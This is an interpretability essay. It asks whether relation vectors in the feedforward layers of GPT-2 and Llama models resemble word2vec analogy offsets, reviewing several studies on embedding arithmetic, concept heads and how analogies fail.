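In the blog post *Mech Interp Puzzle 2*, Nanda looked for the offset in a language model's token embeddings by averaging the difference between countries and their capitals, using only names that are single tokens. For pairs left out of the average, this vector explained 18.58% of the variance, compared with 0.25% for a random vector. The pairs clearly share a direction, but most of the difference between a country and its capital is specific to that pair.

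Nanda cautions that the figure for real word2vec should be closer to 100%, and that the measure tests only the offset's direction, not its length. The 100% figure may be too high, because word2vec's own offsets may be much less uniform than the textbook picture suggests. By the condition above, a shared part of more than half would usually let the literal method find the answer, but in Linzen's tests it did so at most about 2% of the time.

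If f is 18.58%, the offset has to be about 2.7 times its natural length before "Warsaw" scores higher than "Poland". This is only an illustration, since it assumes that the model scores tokens by their distance in embedding space, but it shows that a weakly shared offset could still be enough if a network adds a long version of it.

A feedforward vector and an average of embeddings are different objects, so they need to be compared directly. Lv and colleagues came closest to this when they compared the constant part of a feedforward output with the difference between the unembedding rows for a capital and its country. That difference is an analogy offset. Because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them, it is also the offset between GPT-2's input embeddings.

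Lv and colleagues found that the feedforward vector and the offset were fairly closely aligned in GPT-2 Small and Llama-2-7B, but they measured this after a projection that, at least in GPT-2 Small, discards most of the layer's output. The feedforward vector seems to contain a component in the direction of the offset, along with much else unrelated to these two words.

A better measurement would skip the projection and compare the whole relation vector with the average capital-minus-country difference. A cosine near 1 would mean the two vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. A cosine of 0.3 would be far above chance in 768 dimensions, but would leave 91% of the relation vector's squared length unexplained.

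### Do they belong to the same space?

Token embeddings are a poor place to look for representations of most capitals. Feucht (2026) explains in *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic* that tokenizers split many words, so Llama 2 has embeddings for "Ath" and "ens" but none for "Athens". The model has to combine the tokens in its early layers, and it seems to represent the word's meaning at the last token.

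Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used the hidden states of Llama-2-7b as word vectors. They ran each country and capital through the model after the words "She travelled to", saved the residual stream at the last token, and computed sums such as Athens − Greece + China. At the best layer, the vector nearest to the result was the right capital 47% of the time.

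Feucht and colleagues suspected that other information in the hidden state, such as spelling, was interfering with the arithmetic. To remove it, they used concept induction heads, which are attention heads that copy a word's meaning rather than its exact tokens. Multiplying a head's value and output matrices gives the linear map that the head applies to whatever it attends to. They summed these maps for the 80 strongest concept heads and applied the total to every word's hidden state before doing the arithmetic.

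Accuracy on capitals rose to 80%, about the same as the model gets after reading five solved examples. Summing the maps for all attention heads worked less well, so the choice of heads matters. A transform made from heads that copy exact tokens was better for grammatical relations, such as the one between "code" and "coding". On that task it reached about 80%, compared with about 30% for raw hidden states.

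The search covered only the words in each task, which makes the test easier than one over the whole vocabulary. But it was harder than the original test in that the input words stayed among the candidates, and many wrong answers on the grammatical tasks were input words. With the input words included, even the raw score of 47% looks good. In Linzen's literal test, an input word was the nearest in about 98% of cases, and it would still be the nearest in a shorter list that included it. Linzen's figure covers many relations, not just capitals, but the hidden states of a language model may well have cleaner offsets than word2vec.

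The transform's matrix has full rank, so it does not pick out a true subspace. But keeping only its 256 strongest directions out of 4,096 worked about as well, which means the information used in the arithmetic takes up a small part of the residual stream.

On their project page, Feucht and colleagues write that the vectors Merullo and colleagues found in GPT-2 Medium "may be the very same vectors" as Athens minus Greece in concept space. They think late feedforward layers may have learned to work with the concept heads' output. This fits the order of events, because attention brings the country to the final position before the feedforward layer acts on it. It would also explain how a vector added at "is" could be compatible with a representation the network built at "Poland".

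They label the idea as speculation, and their experiments did not measure feedforward outputs. The models differ too, but Lv and colleagues estimated constant feedforward vectors in Llama-2-7B, which Feucht and colleagues also studied. Computing the cosine between those vectors and the concept-space offset would be a direct test. A better test would be to add the offset to the stream in place of the feedforward output and check whether the model still names the right capital.

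### Do they succeed and fail on the same relations?

The original analogy test covers only 14 relations. Gladkova and colleagues built a more balanced one with 40 relations, 50 word pairs per relation and 99,200 questions. GloVe, a method similar to word2vec, scored 80.4% on the original test but 28.5% on theirs. Scores were fairly high for inflections such as plurals and comparatives, but low for most word formation, such as turning "life" into "lifeless", and for relations such as synonymy.

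Merullo and colleagues cite Gladkova and colleagues for the claim that analogies fail when a relation is not one-to-one, and argue that GPT-2 has the same limitation. Gladkova and colleagues do not offer that explanation, and their results do not fit it well. The relation between "life" and "lifeless" is one-to-one, but their count-based vectors with 1,000 dimensions scored 0% on it at every window size they tried.

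Their test happens to include all six extra relations that Merullo and colleagues tried on GPT-2 Medium. The table gives the count-based vectors' best result across several settings and GPT-2's accuracy after one solved example. The last column shows whether the logit lens ranks the subject near the top before the answer appears.

| Relation | One-to-one? | Word-vector analogies | GPT-2 Medium | Subject visible first? |
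|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun to plural | Yes | 71% | 51.6% | Only sometimes |
| Verb to third person | Yes | 39% | 22.4% | Yes |
| Country to language | No | 29% | 71.2% | No |
| Person to nationality | No | 19% | 73.2% | No |
| "Able" to "unable" | Yes | 13% | 12.0% | Yes |
| Animal to its category | No | 11% | 30.4% | No |

Success with word vectors is a poor guide to which relations show the pattern in GPT-2. Of the six relations, word vectors do best by far on plurals, but plurals show the GPT-2 pattern least clearly of the three one-to-one relations. The paper describes the plural result inconsistently, as a success in the text and as "mostly negative" in a figure caption. Word vectors almost always fail at adding "un-", but that relation shows the pattern in GPT-2. Whether a relation is one-to-one predicts the pattern better than whether word vectors can solve its analogies.

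Even the link to one-to-one relations rests on little evidence. Including the three main tasks, Merullo and colleagues tested nine relations in one model, and only three were not one-to-one. GPT-2's accuracy on the extra tasks ranged from 12.0% to 73.2%. If the curve for "un-" uses only correct answers, as the main experiments did, it is based on about one prompt in eight.

The comparison also mixes two kinds of failure. An analogy fails when it gives the wrong word, but GPT-2 usually gets nationalities right. Only the person's name is missing from the top of the logit lens, and its absence does not rule out a constant vector. To test for such a vector, researchers would have to save the feedforward output from a question about one person's nationality and insert it while the model processes a question about another person's.

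Hidden states in Llama-2-7b give somewhat better evidence of shared failures. Feucht and colleagues found that vector arithmetic failed on opposites, as it must for any symmetric relation, and on several relations where many inputs share an answer. They suggest that such relations may not form parallelograms, though some may just be too complex for the method.

A failed analogy also does not prove that the vectors lack the information. *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning* (Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka, 2016) attributes the problem partly to the noise in an offset taken from a single pair. For example, "queen" differs from "king" in gender, but also because Queen is a rock band. Averaging the offset over many pairs raised the best score on the 40 relations from 28.1% to 34.4%. The transplants in GPT-2 Medium also used a vector from a single prompt, so an average over countries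 might have worked better.

Drozd and colleagues raised the best score further, to 47.7%, with a method that uses no offset. To find the capital of France, it trains a classifier to recognise capitals, then multiplies each word's probability of being a capital by its similarity to "France". Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of two terms, one that favours capitals of any country and one that favours words related to France. Chughtai and colleagues found much the same split in Pythia. The comparison with word2vec may therefore be most useful if we think of the relation vector as a push toward a class of words rather than an exact path from one word to another.

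### Offsets that span the whole network

An analogy offset might also describe the whole computation, from the embedding of the input to the unembedding of the answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested this on their two-step tasks, such as going from a film to its director to the director's birth year. For each task, they fitted one vector to add to the input's average embedding so that the sum came as close as possible to the unembedding row for the answer's first token. With a least-squares fit, this vector is the average difference between the two, which makes it an averaged analogy offset.

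The offset was fitted on 100 examples, and its predictions were compared with the right answers on the rest using cosine similarity. Across 12 tasks in Llama 3 3B, the better the offset fitted, the less visible the intermediate step was in the logit lens (r² = 0.65). The average r² over five models was 0.66. Using a general linear map instead of an offset gave a weaker relationship, with an average r² of 0.53.

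They suggest that pretraining makes some two-step relations simple enough for the model to compute directly, and that the model uses separate steps when it has no such shortcut. This complicates the comparison with word2vec in GPT-2, where Merullo and colleagues treat a visible sequence of steps as the sign of vector arithmetic. In the two-step tasks, the relations that look most like word2vec offsets have the least visible steps.

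Both findings can be right because they concern different tokens. Merullo and colleagues tracked the subject of a one-step question, while Khandelwal and Pavlick tracked the intermediate result of a two-step question. A direct shift from film to birth year would skip the director but could still start from a visible film title.

There are also reasons to doubt that the offset causes the direct route. There were only twelve tasks, and they are hardly independent, since three of them translate antonyms into different languages. The relationship also fell to r² = 0.30 when the patchscope decoder replaced the logit lens.

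Cosine similarity can also overstate the fit when all the answers to a task have similar vectors, as years probably do. An offset that lands near their average will have a high cosine with every one of them, even if it doesn't distinguish 1942 from 1971. Counting how often the right answer is the nearest one would show whether the offset identifies the right answer or only the type of answer.

### What the model does that word2vec does not

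In a word2vec analogy, a person sets the relation "capital of" by choosing France and Paris, whereas a language model has to derive the vector from the words of the prompt or the solved examples. A feedforward output can be the same for every country only because earlier components have already distinguished the relations, and word2vec has no such components.

The model also seems to spread the change over several layers. Each layer receives the residual stream after earlier layers have changed it, so a later layer can correct a mistake for a single country. A word2vec analogy adds the offset once and takes the nearest word as the answer.

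Finally, the two methods score their results against different kinds of vectors. The analogy test compares word vectors with other word vectors, and word2vec users generally discard the context vectors. A language model compares its final state with unembedding rows, which act more like context vectors. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output, but many larger models learn two separate ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions of a perfect fit, an analogy that holds among word vectors also holds among context vectors. The two offsets are proportional only under an extra assumption about how the spaces line up. In a model with separate matrices, the offset between the input embeddings of "Poland" and "Warsaw" could therefore differ from the one that raises the logit of "Warsaw", even if each is the same for every country.
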